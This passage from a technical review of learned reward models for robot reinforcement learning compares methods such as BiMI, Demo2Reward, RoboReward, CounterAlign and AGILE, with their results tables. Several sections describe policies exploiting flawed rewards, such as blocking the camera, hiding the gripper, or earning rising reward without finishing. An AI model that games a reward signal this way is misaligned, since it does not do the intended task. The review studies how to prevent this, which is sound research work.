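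According to the appendix, the researchers had already used similar altered pairs as hard negatives during fine-tuning, but false positive rewards remained. They don't report a version without those negatives, so the negatives may have helped, but they weren't enough. Good validation results didn't guarantee useful rewards either. In Crafter, a survival game, about 98% of the pairs that the reward model accepted in validation were true matches, yet agents trained on its rewards did worse than agents trained without them.

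Huang, Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason why false positive rewards do more harm than missed successes. They treat the reward as an estimate of how promising a state is. If the estimate is never too high, there is a known limit on how much it can mislead the policy. If it is too high for some state, the policy moves towards that state and may meet more overestimates nearby, so the errors can compound. The argument shows that the limit no longer holds when there are overestimates, but it doesn't prove that the policy will do worse.

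Their experiment in the first rooms of Montezuma's Revenge is more convincing. It used artificial rewards computed from the game's internal state, so they could control the errors. The learning score is higher when the agent earns more reward during training.

| Reward added to a bonus for exploring | Learning score | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Correct reward for each instruction | 0.608 | 100% |
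| Small rewards for merely coming near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Rewards for instructions in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

The first row is equivalent to a reward model that misses every success, yet it still performs much better than the rows with either kind of false positive. In the last row, agents kept walking to the door for the final instruction's reward, even though they needed a key to open it.

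The remedy, BiMI, gives a single reward once the similarity passes a threshold, set so that about 90% of true matches pass. It then subtracts the share of time steps in the previous policy's recordings that passed the threshold for the same instruction. If 40% of those steps passed, the reward drops from 1 to 0.6. This correction changes with the policy, unlike a fixed second description.

| Training reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
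|---|---|---|---|
| Game's own reward only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Similarity and exploration bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| BiMI and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI tripled the score in Minigrid, a set of navigation puzzles. Combined with the exploration bonus, it clearly beat the bonus alone in Montezuma's Revenge, but did about equally well in Minigrid and much worse in Crafter. An agent in Crafter has to eat and drink repeatedly to survive, and BiMI reduces the reward for anything that happens often, whether or not it is right. BiMI also would not fix the wrong-drawer problem, because it subtracts the same amount from both drawers' rewards.

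### Writing the comparison into the prompt

Newer reward models can take a longer instruction and answer whether the robot succeeded, so a developer can specify what doesn't count as success. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) first tested a reward model without such exclusions. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model for images and text, whether a simulated robot had placed a nut on a peg, and trained a policy on its answers at every time step. The learned reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task.

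Their method, Demo2Reward, improves the instruction before any policy training. It takes three successful demonstrations and cuts each into clips that end at successive moments. A person or the simulator labels each clip as finished or unfinished. A second model receives some of the first model's mistakes and rewrites the instruction, and the method keeps the new version if it scores better on the clips. The score gives a hundred times more weight to rejecting unfinished clips than to accepting finished ones. To avoid an instruction that rejects everything, the researchers repeat the search ten times and take the best result.

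| Task | Unfinished clips rewarded, before → after | Finished clips rewarded, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

The second row helps explain the exploited reward. Although the error rate was only 5.3%, the model rewarded unfinished clips about nine times as often as finished ones, so the policy had little incentive to finish.

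The rewritten instructions led to better policies, even though the model still missed many successes when using them. In the main experiments, where the model judged only the end of each episode, the rewritten instructions raised success rates by up to 40% on four simulated tasks. With them, a real robot learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as it did with a hand-built success check. RoboReward, a model that Lee and colleagues trained partly on rewritten instructions, produced no useful policy on the four simulated tasks. Gumbsch and colleagues suspect that its training on real robot videos transferred poorly to simulation.

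The figures in the table come from the same clips that guided the search, so they probably overstate how well the new instructions work. Those clips also contain only one kind of failure, a correct but unfinished attempt. Three demonstrations of a robot opening the middle drawer would never show it opening the upper one, so an instruction could reject every unfinished clip and still accept one where the robot opens the wrong drawer.

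Some of the instructions also depend on odd cues. One instruction for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a small green dot near the spout, and one for closing a box requires the box to be off the table. These cues fit the demonstrations, but a policy could learn to produce them without doing the task. The reported policies did not obviously do this. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the instructions may fail if the visual conditions change.

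### What a fixed comparison can correct

This table uses invented similarities for the drawer example to show where each kind of comparison helps. The goal is "open the middle drawer", the neutral baseline is "a robot arm and a cabinet", and the competing goal is "open the upper drawer".

| Video | Similarity to goal | Goal minus neutral baseline | Goal minus competing goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opens | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
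| No drawer opens, gripper fills the picture | 0.34 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Upper drawer opens in plain view | 0.33 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Bottom drawer opens | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Plain similarity ranks the right video last. The neutral baseline corrects for the gripper's bonus but still scores both wrong drawers above the right one, because they too differ from a closed cabinet. The competing goal corrects for the gripper and the upper drawer but not for the bottom drawer, which now scores highest, so a policy trained on this reward would have an incentive to switch to it.

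A developer can add "open the bottom drawer" to the list, and for a cabinet with three drawers that may be enough. In a kitchen, the list of possible mistakes has no obvious end. A longer list can also cause successes to be missed. Suppose it includes "open a drawer", which is true whenever the middle drawer opens. If the two descriptions score equally, the goal's probability can't exceed one half, and with a threshold of 0.9 the robot would never get a reward. The list therefore has to be checked for descriptions that are true when the goal is met, just as training negatives do.

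A list of descriptions doesn't help if the model can't tell them apart. Luo and colleagues conclude that Robometer recognizes the task but not which object the instruction names. Subtracting one drawer's score from another's can't recover a distinction that neither score contains, so fixing this kind of error requires changing the model itself.

When the model does see the difference, a developer could add false descriptions of the policy's recent behaviour to the list during training. This would be the proposed loop without the retraining step. Baumli and colleagues kept their competing goals fixed so that the same behaviour always earned the same reward, and updating the list would give up that consistency.

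## Robot reward models trained on rewritten instructions

Another approach is to put false descriptions into the training data instead of comparing descriptions at scoring time. The largest known test of this on robots is RoboReward, a pair of reward models from Lee and colleagues. Each is a non-contrastive model that takes a video and an instruction and outputs a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (complete success). Training compares each score with its own label, so it penalises a bonus that a video gets regardless of the instruction.

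### From one video to five instructions

Most of the videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations from many laboratories. Lee and colleagues took up to 1,200 episodes from each of its datasets and gave them all a score of 5, since every one is a successful demonstration. They then made failures out of the same videos:

1. GPT-5 mini, a general model from OpenAI, describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state, using one frame per second of video.
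2. From that description, GPT-5 mini plans four new instructions that the same video would fail or only partly fulfil, one for each score from 1 to 4.
3. Qwen3, a small language model that receives only text, writes out the four instructions.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the instructions and scores against the video. If they are inconsistent, the pipeline rejects them and generates new ones.

In the earlier pepper-and-pot example, "place pepper in the shelf" gets partial credit because the robot moved the pepper, while "clean the pot on the stove" gets none.

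The prompts include sensible rules against false negatives. A new instruction must not paraphrase another, follow from the original task or be easier than it. These rules exclude "open a drawer" if the robot opened the upper drawer. New instructions must also match the vocabulary and style of the original, which should make the false ones harder to recognise by their wording. Lee and colleagues don't report a text-only classifier's accuracy, so it is unclear how well this worked.

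The same prompts may exclude the wrong-drawer case, however. An instruction with a score of 3 or 4 must name the same object as the original, not another instance of it, so "Open the middle drawer" could only score 1 or 2. Under the checking prompt, an instruction must be rejected if its main object doesn't match the one in the video, yet the prompt's scoring guide gives "wrong object was handled" as an example of a 1. Depending on how GPT-5 mini resolved this conflict, RoboReward's training data may contain few instructions that apply the same action to a neighbouring object, which are the negatives that Luo and colleagues recommend.

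Using GPT-5 mini for both planning and checking is another weakness. If the model misreads a video in step 1, it may make the same mistake in step 4.

The training set has 45,072 examples, including clipped videos (successful attempts cut short) as behaviour negatives. Of these examples, 7,337 come from RoboArena, a collection of attempts by robot policies, including real failures, that people watched and scored. Lee and colleagues used the data to fine-tune the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. They kept the model's image network fixed, so the new instructions couldn't teach it to pick up visual details it had missed before.

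### What the rewritten instructions added

The benchmark for these models has 2,831 examples, each confirmed by a person. The error is the average distance between the model's score and the correct one, so a score of 4 when the correct score is 5 adds an error of 1 to the average. Lee and colleagues retrained the 4B model without some of the data to see how much each part contributed.

| Training data for the 4B model | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
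|---|---|---|
| None (the original Qwen3-VL) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successful demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same plus rewritten instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same plus rewritten instructions and clipped videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

In the run without rewritten instructions, every Open X-Embodiment video had a score of 5, so the model could learn to score anything that resembled those videos highly. Its overall error was 1.450, worse than that of a model with no robot training. Adding rewritten instructions reduced the error to 1.075, which removed most of the added error, but only the run that also included clipped videos beat the original model.

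The ablation doesn't fully isolate the effect of the rewritten instructions. It has no run with clipped videos alone, so the benefit of adding rewritten instructions to clips is unknown. It also has no run with random instructions from other episodes, which need no rewriting and would equally have taught the model that Open X-Embodiment videos can deserve low scores. The ablation therefore can't show that a carefully written near miss is better than a random mismatch.

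The benchmark also favours the pipeline. Its overall error is an equally weighted average over 23 subsets. Twenty-two come from Open X-Embodiment, where the pipeline generated every example scored below 5, so 96% of the overall figure depends on the kinds of failure the pipeline produces. RoboArena is the remaining subset, although it supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 examples. Human checking removes wrong labels but does not make the failures more natural. The annotators also saw GPT-5 mini's reasoning before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

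On RoboArena itself, the generated data made little difference (0.806 with all of it, 0.797 with none). All the fine-tuned models had already trained on thousands of RoboArena episodes, so this shows only that generated failures added little to real ones from the same kind of robot. A run without RoboArena training data would have tested whether generated failures can replace real ones, which matters more to a developer who has no real failures.

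The 8B model had the lowest overall error of the 22 models on the benchmark, at 0.665, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.691. GPT-5 mini's rank is slightly suspicious because it helped make the labels. But it also beat the larger GPT-5 on RoboArena, where people gave the scores, so its role in labeling can't fully explain its advantage.

### Rewording a true instruction

Several of the image-text models trained on false captions became too sensitive to harmless rewording, and RoboReward could have the same problem. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, using 2,390 videos from Lee and colleagues' benchmark and 21,673 paraphrases of the videos' instructions. They discarded a paraphrase if any of three language models judged that its meaning differed from the original.

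The table gives the percentage of videos that received a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another. The last column covers rewordings that turn an action into a goal state, or the reverse.

| Model | Synonyms | Sentence structure | Action or goal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 7.6 | 16.8 | 20.0 |
| RoboReward 4B | 3.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 15.3 | 19.2 | 25.7 |
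| RoboReward 8B | 3.4 | 10.2 | 11.4 |

RoboReward's training cut contradictions by roughly half or more. This is encouraging because contradictions increased with DAC-LLM and SVLC on captions. Banning paraphrases from the false instructions may be part of the reason, though no experiment tests this.

Jeung and colleagues report errors of 0.26 to 0.45 for RoboReward 8B, far below the 0.665 that Lee and colleagues report, but their errors for Qwen3-VL 8B are as high as Lee and colleagues' or higher. This discrepancy is unexplained. If some of the test episodes were in RoboReward's training data, that would explain its low errors and would also make the model look more stable than it is.

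Jeung and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL 4B with a penalty on inconsistent scores:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{pred}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_{k}\big[R(b,d_k)\big]$$

$L_{\mathrm{pred}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, and the variance is taken over the scores $R(b,d_k)$ of one video under several true descriptions. Contradictions fell to between 4.2% and 5.7%. This drop is relative to the untrained model, whose prediction errors were also about three to four times as large, so ordinary training on correct scores may account for much of the improvement. A developer would also need to train on false descriptions, because a model that scores everything 5 has zero variance and so avoids the variance penalty.

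### Robot trials and offline accuracy

Lee and colleagues used RoboReward 8B to train policies for a real robot arm on two tasks: putting a toy monkey on a yellow towel and pulling out a drawer. Each training run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Reward during training | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
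| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgement | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward produced much better policies than Gemini did. With 20 trials the figures are rough, and a measured 50% could reflect a true success rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The trials also don't show how much the rewritten instructions contributed, because no policy was trained with the original Qwen3-VL 8B as its reward. The box used in the drawer task seems to have had a single drawer, so the trials couldn't test for the wrong-drawer error.

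Lee and colleagues argue that lower reward-model error on a fixed set of videos leads to better policies, and report a correlation of 0.83 between the two. They measured this on three simulated tasks, using an untrained reward model and several checkpoints from training on the simulator's own progress scores, without rewritten instructions. A strong correlation is easier to get when the comparison includes untrained and partly trained models.

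The relationship between offline scores and policy success looks weaker on real robots. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compared the two for 15 combinations of a reward model and a task. Policy success had a correlation of 0.40 with how well the model ranked attempts and 0.24 with how well it detected success. Neither correlation is statistically significant, but with only 15 points a correlation must exceed about 0.51 to reach significance, so the data can't rule out a fairly strong relationship.

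The offline tests did identify one bad reward. For stacking cups, Robometer scored the task at about half of full progress before the robot had moved anything, and training on that reward reduced the policy's success rate from 45% to 5%. Offline accuracy seems more useful for rejecting a broken reward model than for choosing between two reasonable ones.

### Negatives from the same scene

A dataset may already contain good near misses. *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (Myers, He and colleagues, 2023) uses them as negatives to train GRIF, a contrastive model that matches an instruction with the change between the first and last images of a recording. GRIF's embedding specifies the task for a policy that learns by imitating demonstrations. GRIF doesn't supply a reward, but its choice of negatives is relevant to reward models because its loss is InfoNCE in both directions, as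 in CLIP.

He and Myers (2023) explain in a blog post of the same title that, with random negatives, the model often matched instructions to scenes rather than to tasks. An instruction about a mushroom and a metal pot is easy to match if only one video in the batch contains a mushroom. To address this, they drew up to half of the negatives from other recordings of the same scene. Half of each batch of 256 came from shuffled data, and the other half came from recordings in their stored order, which keeps each scene's recordings together.

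These negatives have an advantage over generated descriptions because each one is a real instruction with its own recording, so it enters both halves of the loss. If a batch contains an upper-drawer episode and a middle-drawer episode from the same kitchen, the loss compares the two sentences for each video and the two videos for each sentence. A generated description with no matching video can't provide the second comparison.

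The sampling procedure can only use near misses that someone has already recorded. It also doesn't check whether neighbouring recordings show the same task, which would make them false negatives.

Myers and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write five paraphrases of each instruction and used them as matches. In preliminary tests this slightly improved performance on new instructions, even though some paraphrases were loose, such as "Set the toadstool inside the iron cauldron" for "put the mushroom in the metal pot".

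GRIF clearly outperformed four other methods on 8 of 15 real-robot tasks and matched the best of them on the rest. It failed almost completely when the image network received only the final image and not the change from the first. No experiment removed the same-scene negatives, so their contribution is unknown.

### When a swapped instruction might still be true

In *CounterAlign*, Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026) also take false instructions from the dataset, but select them by similarity. Their reward model judges whether a short sequence of robot movements fits an instruction, given the current camera image. They create negative examples by keeping the image and movements and swapping in another instruction.

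They measure similarity between instructions by comparing demonstrations rather than wording. Another instruction counts as similar to a video's own if at least one of its demonstrations resembles the video in both image and movements. Only instructions in a middle band of similarity become negatives, because less similar ones are too easy to rule out and more similar ones may correctly describe the video. For a video of "open the upper drawer", "pull out the top drawer" should score above the band because people demonstrate both in the same way. Comparing the sentences would be less likely to show that they match. "Open the middle drawer" may also score above the band while the arm is still approaching the cabinet, which is reasonable because the same movements could lead to either drawer.

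Kondoh and colleagues make other pairs by swapping both the instruction and the movements while keeping the image. The new movements come from a demonstration of the new instruction in which the robot had a similar pose, so the pair may well be correct. They treat these pairs as unlabelled and keep the negative label for pairs with only one swap.

The method for learning from such data is called positive-unlabelled learning. It needs examples that are known to be true and a mixed set whose labels are unknown. Let $\pi$ be the share of true pairs in the mixed set. Treat the whole mixed set as false, and call the average loss $L_U^-$. This is too harsh, because the set includes true pairs. To estimate how much they contribute, treat the known matches as false too, call their average loss $L_P^-$, and subtract $\pi L_P^-$. With $L_P^+$ as the usual loss on known matches, the full loss is

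$$L=\pi L_P^+ +\max\big(0,\;L_U^- -\pi L_P^-\big)$$

Suppose 30% of the mixed set is true, $L_U^-$ is 0.9 and $L_P^-$ is 2.0. The false pairs then account for $0.9-0.3\times2.0=0.3$ of the loss. If the model memorises the known matches and becomes very confident about them, $L_P^-$ might rise to 4.0 while $L_U^-$ stays the same. The difference would then be −0.3, but a real loss can't be negative. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, added the maximum with zero to prevent this. When they trained a network to recognise even digits from 100 known examples and 59,900 unlabelled ones, the version without the maximum overfitted badly, while theirs had the lowest test error at the end.

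Robinson and colleagues correct for false negatives with the same kind of subtraction. In robotics, *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) had already applied positive-unlabelled learning to a reward model, with $\pi$ fixed at 0.5.

The method would be harder to use in the proposed loop. The developer must know $\pi$, but in the loop that share rises as the reward model improves. The known matches must also resemble the true pairs in the mixed set. If the known matches are all worded "open the upper drawer" and the hidden ones "pull out the top drawer", the subtraction uses the wrong loss.

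CounterAlign's training objective has one more term, which rewards uncertainty. For a score $p$ between 0 and 1, the entropy is

$$H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The binary entropy of a score $p$, measured in nats, is 0.69 at $p=0.5$ and 0.06 at $p=0.99$. Kondoh and colleagues subtract a multiple of the average entropy from the loss, which penalizes scores near 0 or 1. They report that without this term the reward model overfits and its scores collapse towards 0 and 1. Movements of different quality then get almost the same score, so the policy has little to learn from.

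The final reward combines this model's score with that of a second model, which learns to distinguish the expert's movements from the policy's. The second model retrains as the policy changes, so its negative examples of behaviour stay current. However, the policy only proposes movements for recorded images, and the robot never carries them out during training.

The table gives success rates averaged over the four task suites of LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark. It covers the two tests in which a policy can't succeed by replaying its training data.

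| Training method | Objects moved | Task changed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.8% | 24.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, no swapped pairs | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| Plus swapped pairs as negatives | 38.8% | 31.8% |
| Plus entropy term | 41.0% | 35.8% |
| Plus unlabelled pairs | 37.5% | 40.5% |
| Plus swapped instructions when estimating future reward (full method) | 40.8% | 41.0% |

Using swapped pairs as plain negatives made almost no difference. Combining them with the entropy term and the unlabelled pairs raised success by about 9 points when the task changed, but not when only the objects moved. This makes sense because the instruction matters most when the task changes. Each suite had 100 trials per test, so differences of two or three points could be chance. On a real robot, the full method beat imitation by 5 to 25 points on all four tasks, with 10 trials per task.

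### The search for a complete loop

A non-exhaustive search of preprints up to December 2026 found no study in which a generator writes goal descriptions against the current reward model and the reward model then retrains on them. RoboReward writes its instructions once, without using the reward model's scores, and CounterAlign selects existing instructions by a fixed measure of similarity.

The nearest match for the generator is *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?* (2025), in which language models slightly alter true captions to make them false. The benchmark measures how often CLIP or a similar model scores the altered caption higher than the original. The search is adversarial, but the images and other media are fixed examples, not a policy's behaviour.

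Work on language models comes closer to the full adversarial training loop, but it varies the behaviour instead of the description. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) rewards a generator for wrong reasoning steps that the current reward model accepts, and uses a separate program to check whether each step is wrong. The generator and the reward model train against each other. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) similarly trains a policy to produce bad responses that score highly. The equivalent for a robot would be a policy trained to fail at opening the middle drawer in ways that the reward model scores as success.

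Nobody seems to have tried the loop with goal descriptions, perhaps partly because of the computation required. Lee and colleagues say their pipeline is too slow and complex to run inside reinforcement learning at scale. But the loop would need new descriptions only between rounds of policy training, and only for a sample of recent videos, so the amount of computation doesn't look prohibitive.

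## Reward models trained on failed behaviour

A developer can keep the goal description unchanged and train the reward model on behaviour that fails to meet it. The hard part is collecting enough failures and being sure that they are failures.

### Treating everything the policy does as a failure

The cheapest source of failures is the policy itself. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, trained a policy and a reward model together, using a method they call AGILE. The policy moved coloured blocks around a grid of 25 cells, following instructions such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. The reward model $D(c,s)$ estimates the probability that state $s$ satisfies instruction $c$. Its matches come from a fixed set of instructions paired with correct final states. Its negatives are the states the policy has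 recently visited, each paired with the instruction the policy was following. The loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{(c,s)\sim B}\big[-\log(1-D(c,s))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(c,g)\sim G}\big[-\log D(c,g)\big]$$

where $B$ holds the policy's recent states and $G$ the correct examples. The policy earns a reward of 1 at every step where $D$ exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

If the policy finds a state that the reward model wrongly scores highly, it will visit that state often. The state then becomes a common negative, and its score falls. But the same thing happens to states that satisfy the instruction. The loss labels these as failures too, so the number of false negatives grows as the policy improves and reaches more of them.

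Suppose each batch is half matches and half negatives, and a share $h$ of the negatives are really goal states, distributed like the correct examples. The reward model then minimises its loss by outputting $1/(1+h)$ for goal states and 0 for all others. The output for goal states stays above 0.5 as long as $h$ is below 1, so in theory the policy still gets its reward. But as $h$ grows, separating goal states from the rest reduces the loss by less. Compared with outputting 0.5 every time, it lowers the average loss by 0.53 at $h=0.1$, but by only 0.04 at $h=0.9$.

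Bahdanau and colleagues filter the policy's states before using them as negatives. They rank the states by the reward model's current score and discard the highest-scoring ones, which may be successes. The best setting kept the lowest-scoring 25%. Keeping so few is reasonable because an episode lasts 30 steps and the policy is rewarded for every step it spends in a goal state. A policy that reaches a goal state in eight steps and stays there spends 73% of the episode in goal states, so only about a quarter of its states are real failures.

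With this setting, the policy succeeded in 99.5% of episodes. A policy trained on the true reward learned more slowly and reached 99.9% only with an extra training task. When Bahdanau and colleagues kept more of the states as negatives, learning started faster, but performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps.

They also checked the reward model against the true reward. Missed successes stayed below 3% throughout. False positive rewards were much more common at first, at 20% to 50% during the first 20 million steps, and with weaker filtering they increased again later. Labelling successes as failures leads to too much reward rather than too little, perhaps because the model gradually stops separating successes from failures when most of its negatives are successes, as in the calculation above.

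The filter's weakness is that it ranks states by the same score that the negatives are supposed to correct. It discards high-scoring states whether they are successes or convincing failures. If the reward model scored an open upper drawer as highly as an open middle drawer, the upper drawer would seldom become a negative and the error would persist. Bahdanau and colleagues acknowledge that too strict a filter may remove the most informative negatives, and recommend tuning it for each task. Tuning requires an independent measure of success, which they had in the grid world but a developer may not have for a robot.

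AGILE worked well despite this, perhaps because it had many correct examples. Its best results took about 130,000 of them, and with 8,000 the policy succeeded only 60% of the time.

### Correcting for successes among the negatives

The negative examples need to be updated as the policy changes. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh et al., 2018) compared a fixed classifier, trained on successful states and states from a random policy, with VICE, which retrains the classifier on the current policy's states after every round. A simulated four-legged robot had to crawl to a point three metres away. On average it ended 2.71 metres from the target with the fixed classifier and 0.64 metres with VICE. When a robot arm had to push a cylinder to a target, VICE reduced the final distance from 0.25 to 0.09. In a simple maze both methods worked fairly well. *SERL* (2024), which presents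 a software package for robot learning, explains that a policy trained on a fixed classifier can find states that fool the classifier, and that VICE counters this by labelling every visited state as a negative.

VICE's classifier also has a form that partly protects it from false negatives:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{p(s,a)}{p(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $p$ is the part the classifier learns. When the policy behaves just like the successful examples, $D$ can settle at one half without $p$ falling. This correction works because the policy's probabilities are known. A loop that generates, filters and then checks descriptions doesn't provide a known probability for the descriptions that survive.

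*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) instead treats the policy's behaviour as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Xu and Denil started with a reward model trained on scored examples, but policies exploited it by using the camera's blind spots. In one task, the robot arm dropped an object and still got a high reward because its gripper was out of view. In another, the arm blocked the camera's view of the objects.

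Xu and Denil then added a second network that cancels the reward in states unlike the scored examples. The predicted rewards were too high without this network and too low when it was trained with all the policy's states as negatives. Treating those states as unlabelled gave the smallest errors and the best policies, provided the assumed share of positives among them was about half. They point out that the true share should rise as the policy improves, but they kept the assumed share fixed.

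### Swapping instructions on the policy's own episodes

Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured how much harm the mislabelled successes do and then replaced them with description negatives. Their agent moved around a simulated room, following instructions such as "put the green ball next to the red key". The reward model judged whole episodes, with an expert's demonstrations as matches. The researchers compared several sources of negatives:

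- all of the policy's episodes, each with the instruction it was following;
- only its failed episodes, which they identified with the simulator's true reward;
- all of its episodes, each with a different instruction picked at random;
- the expert's demonstrations, each with a different instruction picked at random.

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. The full set contains as many demonstrations as plain imitation needs to succeed more than 99% of the time, and the small set contains 1/64 as many.

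| Negatives | Picking up, small set | Picking up, full set | Placing side by side, small set | Placing side by side, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's episodes, own instruction | 60.4 | 98.2 | 26.9 | 94.9 |
| Policy's failures only | 98.2 | 99.5 | 66.7 | 97.4 |
| Policy's episodes, swapped instruction | 89.5 | 99.5 | 91.4 | 99.1 |
| Expert's episodes, swapped instruction | 72.5 | 94.6 | 91.0 | 53.1 |
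| Policy's episodes, swapped, plus unfinished demonstrations | 96.5 | 99.3 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
| Expert's episodes, swapped, plus unfinished demonstrations | 93.1 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 99.6 |

Removing the mislabelled successes helped greatly when demonstrations were scarce. Swapping the instructions did nearly as well on one task and better on the other, and it did not require knowing which episodes had succeeded. It may have done better there because a good policy rarely fails, so a reward model trained only on failures gets few new negatives. Swapping the instructions turns every episode into a negative, including the successful ones.

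Swapping instructions on the expert's episodes alone was much less reliable. On the second task, success fell from 91.0% with few demonstrations to 53.1% with many. Żołna and colleagues think the policy exploited the reward model, which had not been trained on the policy's own behaviour. With only three runs, one or two bad ones could account for most of the drop. Still, RoboReward's rewritten instructions have the same limitation wherever they describe demonstrations rather than attempts by the policy being trained.

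A random instruction can also be too easy to reject. If it mentions a key and the room has no key, the reward model can reject the pair without looking at what the agent did. Unfinished demonstrations avoid this problem because they keep the right instruction and room. Adding them helped in most cases, much as clipped videos helped RoboReward.

Swapping instructions on the policy's episodes is closer to the proposed loop than any of the robot experiments so far, because the reward model keeps retraining on false descriptions of what the policy currently does. But the swapped instructions are random and nearly always false, so the method uses no generator or checker. The loss is also computed on each pair separately, so unlike InfoNCE over descriptions, it penalises a bonus that an episode receives under every description. The experiment supports using false descriptions of the policy's current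 behaviour, but doesn't show that adversarially chosen descriptions would work better than random ones.

### Failures from real robots

Bahdanau and colleagues trained for 500 million steps, which no physical robot can do. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that failures are scarce in robot data because they take time, can damage equipment, and are usually filtered out of imitation datasets. They tested three reward models on pairs of real robot attempts that people had ranked. Guessing would match the human ranking on 50% of pairs. The models matched it on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52% to 62% for using tools.

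One of the three had been trained on videos of successes altered to look like failures. Tian and colleagues argue that such videos miss the failures that occur when a robot reacts to its own mistakes. They also put examples of failures in the prompt of a general model, GPT-5. Videos of failed attempts improved its agreement with people more than written accounts of what had gone wrong did. This suggests that some failures are easier to show than to describe, although the written accounts were not description negatives.

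Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, tested more directly whether training on failures helps. They trained a model to say which of two camera images shows more progress on a task. It was right 88.6% of the time when trained only on successful attempts, and 93.6% of the time when the policy's own failures were added. The difference came mostly from comparisons between a success and a failure, where leaving out the failures reduced accuracy by 26%.

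Labelling takes little effort because a person only has to say whether each attempt succeeded. The method then pairs a successful and a failed attempt that began from the same position, and labels the successful one as further along at every moment. This makes some labels meaningless, since the two attempts look almost identical at the start and a failure may only begin near the end. The model did well anyway, so it seems robust to this noise.

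### Which failures are worth collecting

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared four sources of failures for the same five tasks: putting a spoon on a plate, putting tape in a box, taking the lid off a pot, pouring from a cup and stacking cups. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Robometer on each source, along with the same successful demonstrations.

| Source | How the failures arise | Attempts per task | Who labels them |
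|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-guided robot | An operator moves the arm through a failure, and the robot replays it on camera | 5 | A person |
| Policy attempts | An existing robot policy, π0, tries the task | 20 | A person |
| Human video | A person deliberately fails the task by hand | 20 | A person |
| Simulation | A program alters a successful demonstration in a simulated copy of the scene | 30 | The simulator |

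Each label is a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the task the attempt completed. Hand-guided failures take the most work, because the operator has to record the motion, put the objects back and run it again. A policy attempt takes about half as long to collect. Human video needs no robot, and simulated failures take almost no work once someone has built the scene.

The researchers then used the adapted reward models to train π0 on three of the tasks with a real robot. The average success rate was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73.3% with the adapted versions. Hand-guided failures gave the highest average. But each average comes from only 60 trials, so the best adapted version had 44 successes and the worst had 36, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer with little money could reasonably choose one of the cheaper sources of failures.

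Part of the improvement came from fixing the reward for stacking cups, where the original Robometer counted already stacked cups as progress. On the easiest task, removing the lid, the original reward achieved 80% and the adapted ones between 70% and 100%, so adaptation did not help every time.

These trials also don't test whether a learned reward resists exploitation when used alone, because the training reward combined Robometer's score with a person's record of whether each attempt succeeded. A policy that got a high Robometer score for a failed attempt would still have lost reward for failing. The human label was not a complete safeguard, though, since using the original Robometer greatly hurt performance on the cup task.

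#### When more failures made the model worse

Training a policy for every version of the reward model would have taken too long, so Thiruvenkadam and colleagues also tested the reward models on 250 recorded attempts, 50 for each task. With five examples per task, every source of examples improved Robometer. Hand-guided failures helped most. Robometer also ranked attempts better after training on human video than after training on the policy's own failures, even though the video shows a hand instead of a robot.

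More data helped only up to a point. Ten policy attempts per task were as useful as five hand-guided ones, but twenty left the model worse than it was without adaptation. Simulated failures also helped up to ten per task but did harm at 25 to 30. The amount of human video made little difference.

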